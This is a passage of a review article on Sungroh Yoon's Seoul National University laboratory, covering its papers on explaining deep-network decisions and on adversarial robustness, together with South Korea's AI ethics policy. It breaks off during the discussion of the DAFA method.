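# Sungroh Yoon's research on explainable and robust deep learning

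## The laboratory and what it says about safe deployment

Sungroh Yoon (윤성로) is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University in South Korea, where he leads the Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory works on deep learning, the kind of machine learning that trains large layered networks on data. Part of its research is on whether people can rely on such networks. This work covers how to explain their decisions, make them resist deliberate attack and check them once they are in use.

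Yoon studied electrical engineering at Seoul National University (SNU) and then at Stanford, where he earned his doctorate. His CV on the *People* page of SNU's Data Science Laboratory also lists a postdoctoral post at Stanford in electrical engineering and genetics, a senior engineer position at Intel, and an assistant professorship at Korea University from 2007 to 2012. From 2020 to 2022 he chaired the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a body directly under South Korea's president. The government produced AI ethics standards and a strategy for trustworthy AI in those years, so readers might naturally look for a link between his policy work and the laboratory's papers.

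### Why a deep network is hard to trust

A classifier for chest X-rays might give each image a score for pneumonia. It computes the score from the brightness of each pixel, through many layers of multiplication and addition that use millions of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train the classifier on X-rays that doctors have labelled, without writing any rules for pneumonia. They repeatedly adjust the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels.

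When a pneumonia classifier gives a patient a score of 0.93, the reason lies in its weights, in a form no radiologist can read, and it may be a bad reason. Suppose most of the pneumonia images came from one hospital, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner of the film. A network could do very well in testing by finding the mark.

One way to catch this is attribution, which scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the model's output. High scores in the corner of the film would show that the model was using that area. Other methods build the explanation into the model. Some models compare new inputs with prototypes, which are learned example patterns, so a doctor can see which patch of lung resembled which pattern. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as fluid in the lung or an enlarged heart, and then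 bases its decision only on those concepts. A doctor who disagrees about the fluid can correct that value and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Even a classifier that relies on sensible evidence can fail if someone tampers with the image. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Given an X-ray *x* with correct label *y*, a network *f* and a loss *L*, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than a small limit ε. Attackers usually use the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, to choose which way to nudge each pixel. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original and altered X-rays.

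In adversarial training, engineers build adversarial examples against the current network at each step and train on them, so that the weights come to minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker could find within the budget. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered films right and 500 right after a stated attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy is specific to the attack used, and a better attack may lower it. It can also be misleadingly high because of gradient masking, in which the defence hides the slope that the attack follows. The attack then fails, but other search methods can still find the weakness.

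The last difficulty, distribution shift, can arise without an attacker. It is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or start to see older patients, so that its films no longer look like those in the training set. An out-of-distribution input is a more extreme case, of a kind the model was not trained to handle. An X-ray of a hand will still get a pneumonia score unless a check rejects it. One remedy for shift is test-time adaptation, which updates the model on unlabelled films as they come in. Without labels, the model has to learn partly from its own predictions, and wrong predictions can make it worse.

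Progress on one of these problems does not automatically carry over to the others. A classifier may show its prototypes clearly and still mislabel an image after a tiny change to its pixels.

### How the laboratory presents the work

The laboratory's public description has no separate heading for trust or safety. In September 2026, the Data Science Laboratory at SNU listed four research topics: deep learning, artificial intelligence, industrial AI and intelligent healthcare. The stated aim of the artificial intelligence topic is algorithms that are "scalable and accurate". The healthcare topic includes precision medicine, genomics and digital healthcare, where a wrong answer could hurt someone, but its short description is about discovering knowledge and does not cover how to check a model before a clinic uses it.

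Of the 47 postdoctoral researchers and students the laboratory listed in July 2026, five gave "Responsible AI" as an area of interest, two gave "Mechanistic Interpretability" (the study of what the inner parts of a network compute) and one gave "Explainable AI". Thirteen gave large language models. None gave adversarial robustness, although the laboratory had published on it as recently as 2025.

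A group's publications are better evidence of what it does than its web pages. ML Anthology's index page *Yoon, Sungroh* has 73 entries, and by a fairly strict count 18 of them, about a quarter, deal with explanation, attack or reliability in use. Much of the rest is on speech synthesis, image generation and image segmentation. The table below lists those 18 papers and two more from language-processing venues. One is on input marginalization, a method for scoring the words in a sentence. The other is on GrounDial, a method for safer chatbot replies, and appears in dblp's fuller list, *Sungroh Yoon*.

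| Year | Venue | First author | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explaining decisions** | | | |
| 2020 | EMNLP | Siwon Kim | Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization |
| 2020 | ECCV | Dahuin Jung | iCaps |
| 2021 | CVPR | Eunji Kim | XProtoNet |
| 2023 | ICML | Eunji Kim | Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models |
| 2023 | ICML | Hyeongrok Han | On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability |
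| 2025 | NeurIPS | Eunji Kim | Interpretable Next-Token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head |
| **Resisting attack** | | | |
| 2020 | CVPR | Saehyung Lee | Adversarial Vertex Mixup |
| 2021 | ICLR | Saehyung Lee | Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data |
| 2021 | ICCV | Jisoo Mok | AdvRush |
| 2024 | ICLR | Hyungyu Lee | DAFA |
| 2025 | JMLR | Hyungyu Lee | Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness |
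| **Reliability and audits** | | | |
| 2022 | AAAI | Siwon Kim | Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Siwon Kim | ProPILE |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Sangha Park | On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection |
| 2024 | EACL Findings | Siwon Kim | GrounDial |
| 2024 | ICLR | Jonghyun Lee | Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation |
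| 2024 | ECCV | Yeongtak Oh | Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Saehyung Lee | Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data |
| 2025 | AAAI | HyunGi Kim | Battling the Non-Stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-Time Adaptation |
| 2025 | CVPR | Eunji Kim | Rethinking Training for De-Biasing Text-to-Image Generation |

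Yoon is the last author, usually the senior one, on all of these papers except ProPILE and the paper on next-token prediction. The first authors did much to shape the agenda. Four of them (Siwon Kim, Eunji Kim, Saehyung Lee and Hyungyu Lee) led 13 of the 20 papers, and all four are now listed as alumni, at Amazon, Microsoft and CUBIG. Jisoo Mok, who led the only other paper on adversarial attack, has also left. These departures probably explain why no current member lists robustness as a research area, and they are a reason for caution about treating these papers as an ongoing programme of the laboratory.

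### The fullest statement comes from a student

The closest thing to a framework for safe deployment is a doctoral thesis that Yoon supervised, Siwon Kim's *Responsible AI for Foundation Models* (2024). It covers explainability, fairness, privacy and safety in foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and image generators. For explainability, Kim uses input marginalization and credits it with correcting the importance that earlier methods gave to articles and punctuation marks. On fairness, Kim showed that image generators produce demographically biased pictures for certain prompts and looked for ways to get more balanced ones. For privacy, ProPILE lets people test whether a language model will leak their personal details, and for safety, GrounDial steers a chatbot's replies towards social norms.

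Kim's methods are all meant to be efficient, since none needs further training of the model's weights. This would suit a hospital that has bought a classifier but has neither the data nor the computers to retrain it. The fairness method may still involve some training, however. The Korean abstract describes it as based on prefix tuning, which learns a short run of extra input values while the model stays fixed. Leaving the weights unchanged also has a drawback. If a model has memorised someone's phone number, a tool that detects the leak does not remove the number from the model.

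The thesis also poorly represents the table as a whole. Its four headings do not include robustness, so the five papers on adversarial attack and those on distribution shift fall outside it. Kim prefers to keep weights fixed, but much of the other work depends on training them. Adversarial training changes the weights, and a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model has to learn its prototypes or concepts in training. The thesis is one student's account of responsible AI, written under Yoon's supervision, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the position of Yoon or the laboratory.

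### What the committee did, and what Yoon said

South Korea's "people-centred" AI ethics standards date from 23 December 2020, during Yoon's chairmanship of the presidential committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced them in a press release, *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능(AI) 윤리기준 마련* (2020). According to the release, the ministry and a state policy institute, the Korea Information Society Development Institute, prepared the standards and brought them to a plenary session of the committee. A research group of ethics specialists had started on the draft that April, and a public hearing followed on 7 December. The committee's visible role was to host the plenary session. The release quotes the minister, Choi Ki-young, and does not mention Yoon.

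The standards are voluntary and consist of three principles (human dignity, the common good, and the fitness of technology to its purpose) and ten requirements. Several clauses are relevant to the X-ray classifier. Developers should make AI safe and robust enough not to harm people, and should try to let users take control when the system is clearly wrong. They should also try to make AI explainable to a level that suits the situation, taking into account conflicts with other principles. The standards include no test a hospital could use to tell whether a classifier had reached that level.

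The government gave more technical detail on 13 May 2021 in the joint ministries' draft strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021). It lists safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness as the main components of trustworthiness. It defines robustness as keeping the performance the user intended under outside interference and in extreme operating conditions, which covers both adversarial attacks and unfamiliar scanners. Safety means preventing harm to people and surroundings from a system's actions based on its predictions. In Kim's thesis, safety refers to a chatbot's manners, so the two documents agree on less than their headings suggest.

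The ministries also backed the list with funding. They counted 29.5 billion won of research already under way, including 18.47 billion for explainability and about 6 billion for robustness and security, and planned another 45 billion won for explainability from 2022 to 2026. Researchers were already trying out explainable AI in medical imaging, among other fields. One aim of the new funding was a "plug-and-play" method that could add explanations to systems designed without them. This resembles Kim's preference for leaving a finished model alone, but no evidence shows that either influenced the other. The committee's role in the strategy is unconfirmed. The implementation plan assigns the work to the science ministry, other ministries and a set of public institutes.

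A limited search in Korean found no statement by Yoon on trustworthy or explainable AI, either from his term as chairman of the presidential committee or from 2025 and 2026, and none in which he connected the laboratory's papers to policy. Such statements may well exist, since a chairman has many occasions to speak. At a conference the committee hosted in November 2020, the futurist Jason Schenker described the government's task as balancing the benefits and risks of data and technology, as Jo reported in *AI Will Determine the Fate of Nations* (2020).

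On 21 August 2026, after Yoon had left the post, the government issued new national AI ethics principles, the joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026). Their preface adds people's over-reliance on AI and the weakening of human autonomy to the list of concerns.

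## Experiments on explaining model decisions

One way to guard against over-reliance on a model is to accompany each answer with reasons people can check. Some papers from Yoon's laboratory explain a trained model by altering its input and recording how the output changes. Others build explanations into the model itself, using prototypes or concepts.

Researchers have to test explanations added after training differently from those built into a model. An explanation added after training may be wrong about the model, so researchers check whether removing a high-scoring word changes the answer, or whether scrambling the model's weights changes the scores. A model built to be explainable uses prototypes or concepts to make its decisions. The open questions for such models are how much accuracy the design loses and whether the prototypes or concepts mean what people think they do.

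### Scoring the words in a sentence

The simplest way to score a word's importance is to remove it and measure how much the prediction changes. A common version in 2020 replaced the word with a blank, coded as zero. But the ordinary sentences used to train a classifier contain no such blanks, and networks tend to lose confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. Part of the drop in confidence is therefore caused by the blank itself and would occur whichever word it replaced.

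In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) used a film review as an example: "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier's probability for the original sentence was 0.979. It fell to 0.890 when they blanked out the second comma, which carries no opinion, but only to 0.977 when they replaced that comma with the word "a".

Their remedy was to ask how the classifier would respond if some other plausible word stood there. They hid the word and used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate how likely each candidate was. They then averaged the classifier's output over the candidates:

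*p*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ) = Σ_w *p*(*w* | *x*₋ᵢ) · *p*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ, *w*)

Here *x*₋ᵢ is the sentence without word *i*, *y* is the predicted class and *w* runs over the vocabulary. BERT supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. The word's score is the drop in log-odds from the original sentence to this average:

*a*ᵢ = log₂ odds *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ odds *p*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ), where odds *p* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

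In an invented example, a classifier gives "The plot is dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative. For the last word, BERT assigns probabilities of 50% to "simple", 30% to "gripping" and 20% to "dull", and the classifier gives those versions probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.95. The average is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.455. The odds fall from 19 to about 0.83, so "dull" scores 4.5. Likely replacements for "is", such as "was" and "seems", barely change the classifier's output. If they bring the average to 0.943, "is" scores 0.2. Replacing "is" with a blank might have cut the probability to 0.80 only because the input looked unusual, and zeroing would then have given a score of 2.2 to a word that carries little sentiment.

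Siwon Kim and colleagues compared their method, input marginalization, with zeroing on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In the main test, they replaced the highest-scoring words, up to a fifth of the sentence, with words sampled from BERT. If the explanation is good, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. The area over 700 sentences was 0.497 for input marginalization and 0.528 for zeroing. Words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with zeroing. The ten top-scoring words included 72% of the relevant sentiment words, compared with 64% for zeroing, although ten words is about half of a typical sentence in this dataset.

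In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced the main result but found a problem with it, because the test and the method being tested both used BERT to replace words. They added a competing method that the original paper had left out, which deletes the word instead of replacing it, and this method closed the gap.

| Test | Better score | Input marginalization | Simple deletion |
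|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, replacing words with BERT | Lower | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Area under the curve, deleting words | Lower | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Accuracy after retraining without the top 10% of words | Lower | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Overlap with human highlights | Higher | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| Word scores that change sign when the classifier's last layer is random | Higher | 62% | 71% |

The first two rows do not show which method is better, because each test favours the method that resembles it. The retraining test is fairer, because the new classifier has learned from sentences with the same gaps. On that test, simple deletion scored slightly better at 10% of words, and the difference was not statistically significant at 20% and 30%. On long passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, deletion agreed much better with human highlights, with an F1 score (which combines precision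 and recall) of 0.232 against 0.093.

Pham and colleagues also traced a fault to the formula itself. If BERT assigns almost all the probability to the original word, the average is almost identical to the original prediction and the score is close to zero, however much the classifier depends on the word. In the invented example, if BERT had given "dull" 98% and "simple" 2%, the score of "dull" would have dropped from 4.5 to about 0.25 with no change in the classifier. *Double Trouble* gives the real example of "hot air balloons", where any two of the words make the third easy to predict. All three words scored near zero, and still did after the researchers randomised the classifier. Such cases are common, since BERT predicted the hidden word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

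The gap left by deleting one word also seems to have confused the film-review classifier very little, since its accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. BERT's replacements were more useful with LIME, an older method that removes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. Filling those gaps improved LIME slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, but did not improve its agreement with human highlights. Siwon Kim's 2024 thesis still relies on input marginalization for explainability, but for single words the evidence gives little reason to prefer it to deletion.

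### Diagnosis by resemblance

XProtoNet, which Eunji Kim led, makes the explanation part of the diagnosis. ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model, compares its prototypes with image patches that are all the same size. No single patch size works well for chest X-rays, because an enlarged heart fills much of the film while a nodule is a small spot.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *XProtoNet*, therefore had the network predict the region first. For each prototype it produces an occurrence map, which gives every location on the film a weight between 0 and 1 according to how likely the sign is to appear there. It multiplies the image features at each location by these weights and adds them up, so that a region of any size becomes one list of 128 numbers. Next, it measures the similarity *s* between this list and the prototype on a scale from −1 to 1. Each disease has three prototypes, and the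 diagnosis is a weighted sum of the three similarities, which a sigmoid function σ squeezes into a score between 0 and 1:

*p*(disease | *x*) = σ( Σₖ *w*ₖ · *s*(*x*, *p*ₖ) )

After training, the researchers replaced each prototype with its closest match in the training X-rays. A radiologist can therefore look at a real patient's X-ray with the region outlined, see the similarity score and redo the final sum by hand. But the 128 numbers still come from an ordinary deep network, so the radiologist can see that two regions count as similar but has to guess why.

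The experiments used a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, with 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients and labels for 14 diseases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the disease above a random X-ray without it. XProtoNet averaged 0.820 over the 14 diseases, compared with 0.792 for the best ProtoPNet-style model with fixed patches and 0.814 for the best black-box model on the same underlying network. With DenseNet-121 as the underlying network, XProtoNet reached 0.822 and the best competing model 0.821. These figures date from 2021 and are of little use for judging today's classifiers, but they show that XProtoNet's design did not reduce accuracy compared with other models of the time.

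Almost half of the average gain over fixed patches comes from hernia, for which the AUC rose from 0.714 to 0.896. Most of the other gains were between 0.01 and 0.03. Nobody can check the region predicted for hernia, because the dataset has boxes marking the location of only eight diseases, on 880 of the test films, and hernia is not one of them. Eunji Kim and colleagues compared these boxes with the predicted regions in example images, where the two matched well, but gave no overall score for the overlap.

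In a further experiment, the researchers retrained XProtoNet so that its prototypes had to lie inside the boxes. The mean AUC was 0.850, against 0.849 without that rule. (Both are higher than 0.820 because this experiment split the data differently.) A hospital could in principle require the model to use signs its own doctors had marked, without losing accuracy. The paper includes no test with clinicians.

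Later work on prototypes gives mixed support for XProtoNet's approach. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) says XProtoNet's flexible regions address ProtoPNet's difficulty with signs of varying size. But *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) examined the prototypes learned by three models and judged only 28% to 36% of them relevant. When they could use ten prototypes, the same models were better than a black-box model at finding the suspicious region. A model can evidently find the right region even when most of its prototypes are of no use to a doctor. XProtoNet was not among the three models, and the 2021 XProtoNet paper has no comparable count of relevant prototypes.

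### Concepts the model is unsure about

A prototype shows the user a region but does not identify which feature in it matters. A concept bottleneck model names the feature, but the usual version can be confidently wrong about something the image does not show, such as the belly colour of a bird photographed from behind. The standard training labels make this worse because the main bird dataset gives every image the labels of its species, including a belly colour even when the belly is not visible.

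Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the network place each concept as a cloud instead of a point. Each concept, such as "yellow belly", has its own space with two learned landmarks, *z*⁺ for present and *z*⁻ for absent. The network turns the image into a normal distribution in that space, with a mean and a variance. It draws sample points *z* from the distribution and converts each into a probability according to which landmark is nearer:

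*p*(present | *z*) = σ( *a* · ( ‖*z* − *z*⁻‖ − ‖*z* − *z*⁺‖ ) )

The number *a* is a positive scale that the network learns. The average over the samples is the concept's probability, and the spread of the cloud is its uncertainty. A further layer combines the concepts to predict the species and carries their uncertainty into that prediction, so a user can trace doubt about the species back to doubt about a concept such as the wing pattern. A version for chest X-rays could warn a doctor that the edge of the heart was too unclear to judge its size, but the published experiments used only digits, birds and other animals.

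On the bird dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species and 112 concepts, the probabilistic model identified the correct species 71.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 75.9% for the concept embedding model. Concept accuracy was about 95.5% for all three. The concept embedding model is more accurate on species because its concept representations carry extra information that helps to identify them, which makes the concepts a less complete account of the decision.

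The uncertainty estimates were sensible. When Eunji Kim and colleagues covered a square in the middle of each image, uncertainty rose in a larger share of images than with any of the alternatives they tried. They also sorted the test images into ten groups by uncertainty and found more errors in the less certain groups. This is probably the paper's most practical result, because users can check the least certain answers first.

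They then tested corrections by replacing wrong concepts with the right ones from the dataset, one group of related concepts at a time. Species accuracy rose to 100%, and it rose faster when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because every image of a species has the same concept labels. Correcting all of them in effect gives the model the official description of the species, which a birdwatcher with one blurred photograph would not have.

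All these models can also leak information, because the final layer reads each concept's whole position in its space, and that position can hold more than whether the concept is present. Eunji Kim and colleagues named this leakage as an unsolved limitation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises the same objection and proposes an alternative in which the model must also predict each internal representation from its concept alone, which leaves less room for other information. Without some such limit, a doctor who corrects "fluid in the lung" cannot be sure that the correction changes everything the model took from that part of the film.

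Other researchers have since improved on the 2023 design. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting one concept also updates the ones that usually go with it, which saves the user work. In *EQ-CBM*, Sangwon Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) also modelled uncertainty and reported higher accuracy than the leading methods on both concepts and final answers.

### Language models and image descriptions

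Eunji Kim's later work applies the built-in approach to text. It starts from the induction head, a mechanism that language models develop in ordinary training. If a prompt contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this as a two-layer process. The first layer records which word came before each word, and the second uses that record to find B when A reappears.

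Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, built a model that predicts the next token by searching the input for earlier passages that resemble the latest words. It uses both exact matches and approximate ones that a neural network scores. Suppose a radiology report contains "no sign of pneumonia" and later "no evidence of". An exact search for the last three words finds nothing, but an approximate search could find "no sign of" and predict "pneumonia". The user can see which earlier passage the prediction came from.

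The model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) up to 25 percentage points more accurately than other interpretable models, which narrowed the gap with large black-box models but did not close it. The approximate matches are also harder to check than the exact ones, since the user has to trust the network's measure of similarity. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives some theoretical support for including them. It proves that a two-layer induction head can do approximate matching of this kind, giving more weight to earlier passages that share more positions with the current one, though the proof is for artificial sequences with simple rules. The generalized induction head replaces a language model and does not explain one, so it can't show why an existing chatbot gave a particular answer.

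SAVE, by Sangha Park, Seungryong Yoo, Jisoo Mok and Yoon, works on existing models that describe images. It aims to reduce object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not in the image. They presented it at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of visual features, cites it. SAVE uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features with only a few active at once. The hope is that people can name each feature. SAVE uses these features to strengthen the visual information in the model. The obvious measure of success is fewer hallucinated objects, but a model could improve on that measure even if people had misunderstood what the features stood for.

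### Explanations after a model shrinks

Engineers often shrink a model by knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". Hyeongrok Han and colleagues at the laboratory reported in 2023 that distillation can affect a model's interpretability. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that a student's explanations may not match its teacher's. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a 152-layer image classifier into a 34-layer one under five settings. In all five, the fine-grained attribution was worse than in a network trained without distillation. The student learned the approximate location of relevant image regions more readily than the pixel-level detail. A hospital that buys a compact version of a classifier should therefore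 ask for tests of that version's explanations.

### Whether people decide better

Even a good result on these tests is inconclusive. If the predicted region matches a box, the model has used the right part of the film, but it may have reacted to a drainage tube there and not to the disease. Scoring explanations by their agreement with human highlights can favour unfaithful ones, because when a classifier relies on an irrelevant clue, a faithful explanation should point to that clue and so disagree with the annotators. Deletion tests measure the model's own behaviour most directly, though *Double Trouble* shows how easily the choice of replacement for the deleted input can determine which method scores best.

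None of these experiments measures whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. In the papers on input marginalization, XProtoNet and probabilistic concepts, nobody used an explanation to make a decision. The corrections to the bird concepts came from the dataset's labels, not from users.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical users, suggests that explanations could either help or hurt performance. People did better when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, and worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. A fair trial of XProtoNet would have radiologists read films with only the model's diagnosis and with both the diagnosis and the prototypes, and would include films that the model gets wrong. If its prototypes were irrelevant as often as those in the breast-cancer models, they could lead a radiologist to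 reject a correct diagnosis.

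## Tests of resistance to adversarial attack

An explanation may help a radiologist notice a model's mistake, but it does not prevent someone from altering the image to cause one. Yoon's group has worked on this problem since at least 2016, when one of his doctoral students, in *Robust Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, added a term to the training loss that shrinks the difference between original and adversarial samples.

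In *PuVAE*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) tried to clean the image before it reaches the classifier. Their generative network redraws the image once for each possible class and passes on the version closest to the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this raised accuracy under attack from below 10% to 32–36%, compared with about 80% on unaltered images. They built the attacks against the classifier alone, so the figures may not hold against an attacker who knows about the cleaning step.

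### What a robust accuracy figure means

The group's later papers mostly use adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as a problem of robust optimisation. Its usual form is:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_‖δ‖∞≤ε *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker searches for the change δ that makes the loss largest while keeping ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, within the limit ε. In the outer minimum, the engineer searches for weights θ that keep the resulting loss small on average (E) over images *x* and labels *y* drawn from the data *D*.

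Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds ε. Training therefore covers only the changes that PGD finds.

Robust accuracy depends on the dataset, the attack, and the limit on how much the attack can change each image. Most figures below are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The limit is usually 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 8. FGSM, the weakest common attack, takes a single step. PGD takes many, and the CW attack uses a different loss. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which does not use gradients, and is much less likely to overestimate robustness. Some later papers use adaptive auto attack, a faster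 test meant to be similarly reliable.

### Vertex Mixup: training beyond the attack

A network can learn to resist attacks on most of its training images but still fail on about half of new ones. In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) attributed this to features that look more reliable in the training set than they are.

In their simplified model, an image has one robust feature, which is closely tied to the label, and *d* weak ones. Because the training set is small, *c* of the weak features look as reliable as the robust one by chance. Adversarial training drives the weights of the other weak features to zero, but the most robust classifier on new images would give each of those features a weight of *c* / (*cd* + 2*c* + 1). With ten weak features, two of which look reliable by chance, that weight is 2 / (20 + 4 + 1) = 0.08, so the other eight should together have 0.64 of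 a total weight of 1.

The remedy is to train on a wider range of points with less certain labels. For each image, the method finds the adversarial change δ and goes γ times as far, to a point called the adversarial vertex, *x*ᵥ = *x* + γδ. It then picks a random point on the line between the image and the vertex and blends the labels in the same proportion:

*x̂* = α*x* + (1 − α)*x*ᵥ

*ŷ* = αφ(*y*, λ₁) + (1 − α)φ(*y*, λ₂)

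The number α is random and lies between 0 and 1. The function φ(*y*, λ) gives the correct class a share λ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. For CIFAR-10, Saehyung Lee and colleagues set γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, λ₂ = 0.1 gives every class an equal share of the label at the vertex.

Suppose a pixel in a photograph of a cat has the value 100, the attack would raise it to 108, and the vertex is at 116. If α is 0.75, that pixel in the training image has the value 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 116 = 104. The image's label is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 77.5% cat, with 2.5% for each of the nine other classes. Ordinary adversarial training would use the value 108 and label the image 100% cat.

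On CIFAR-10, Vertex Mixup had 93.2% clean accuracy, compared with 86.9% for ordinary adversarial training and 95.5% for a network with no defence. Its robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD was 58.2%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary adversarial training and about 51% for plain label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. In a separate comparison, Vertex Mixup outperformed TRADES by 5.4 points on clean images and 1.7 points under PGD. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that balances the loss on clean images against a penalty for outputs that change under attack.

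The gain against the CW attack was smaller, from 47.4% to 53.6%. Saehyung Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the method might not withstand types of attack not used in training.

### Learning from unrelated images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and more photographs of the right classes can be hard to find. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, used photographs of other things instead. They gave each photograph a uniform label (10% for every class on CIFAR-10), attacked the image in the usual way and added it to the training data.

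Training on unrelated images with uniform labels can help because these images often share the fine textures and patterns that attackers exploit. A picture of a cartoon character, for example, may contain a faint pattern that the network associates with trucks. Giving the picture a uniform label trains the network not to treat that pattern as evidence for any class.

The paper analyzes this effect in a simple linear classifier. Training on an unrelated image reduces the weight of each weak feature at a rate of about ½(η + λ), where η measures how strongly the weak features point to some label and λ is the size of the attacker's shift. The robust feature's weight falls at a rate of at most about ½λ. If η is 3 and λ is 1, the weak features lose weight at least about four times as fast. Because the robust feature also loses some weight, training must still include ordinary images to keep that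 weight up.

Using images from a large web collection raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack from 48.3% to 50.0% when the researchers started from PGD training, and from 52.8% to 54.6% when they started from TRADES. The gain was larger, from 48.3% to 53.8%, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, though clean accuracy fell by about one point. Even pictures of characters from *The Simpsons* helped against PGD attacks. The researchers could not predict which collection would work best for a given task, so users of the method would have to find out by trial.

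### Searching for a robust design

Engineers can change a network's layout as well as its weights. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) searches automatically for a layout that is harder to attack. The search penalises layouts in which the gradient of the loss changes sharply when the image changes slightly, since a sharply curved loss lets an attacker increase the loss quickly with small changes to the image.

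After the same adversarial training, the AdvRush architecture had 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.05% accuracy against AutoAttack, while the best rival, RobNet-free, had 85.0% and 48.56%. The paper's introduction gives the lead over RobNet-free as 3.04 percentage points, but the figures in its results table give 1.49. The architecture does not replace adversarial training, because with ordinary training its accuracy against PGD is close to zero.

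### The classes an average hides

An attacker can target a network's weakest class. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES averaged 49.8% robust accuracy, but only 21.3% on cats, its worst class. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause and found that the network mostly mistook attacked cats for similar animals, especially dogs.

They then trained networks on five classes, cats and four others. Cats were the hardest class when the other four were animals, but the same cat images were the easiest when the other four were vehicles. They also proved, for two classes with simple bell-shaped distributions, that the harder class's error and the difference in error between the two classes both shrink as the classes move apart.

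Earlier methods had helped cats mainly by holding back easy classes such as trucks. DAFA takes more from the classes nearby. It first trains normally for a while and records *p*ᵢ(*j*), the average probability that the network gives to class *j* when the image belongs to class *i*. Each class then gets a weight:

*W*ᵢ = 1 + λ Σ_j≠i ( **1**[*p*ᵢ(*i*) < *p*ⱼ(*j*)] · *p*ᵢ(*j*)*p*ⱼ(*j*) − **1**[*p*ᵢ(*i*) > *p*ⱼ(*j*)] · *p*ⱼ(*i*)*p*ᵢ(*i*) )

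Here **1**[…] is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the overall strength. For every pair of classes, weight moves from the easier class to the harder one, and more moves if the network tends to confuse the two.

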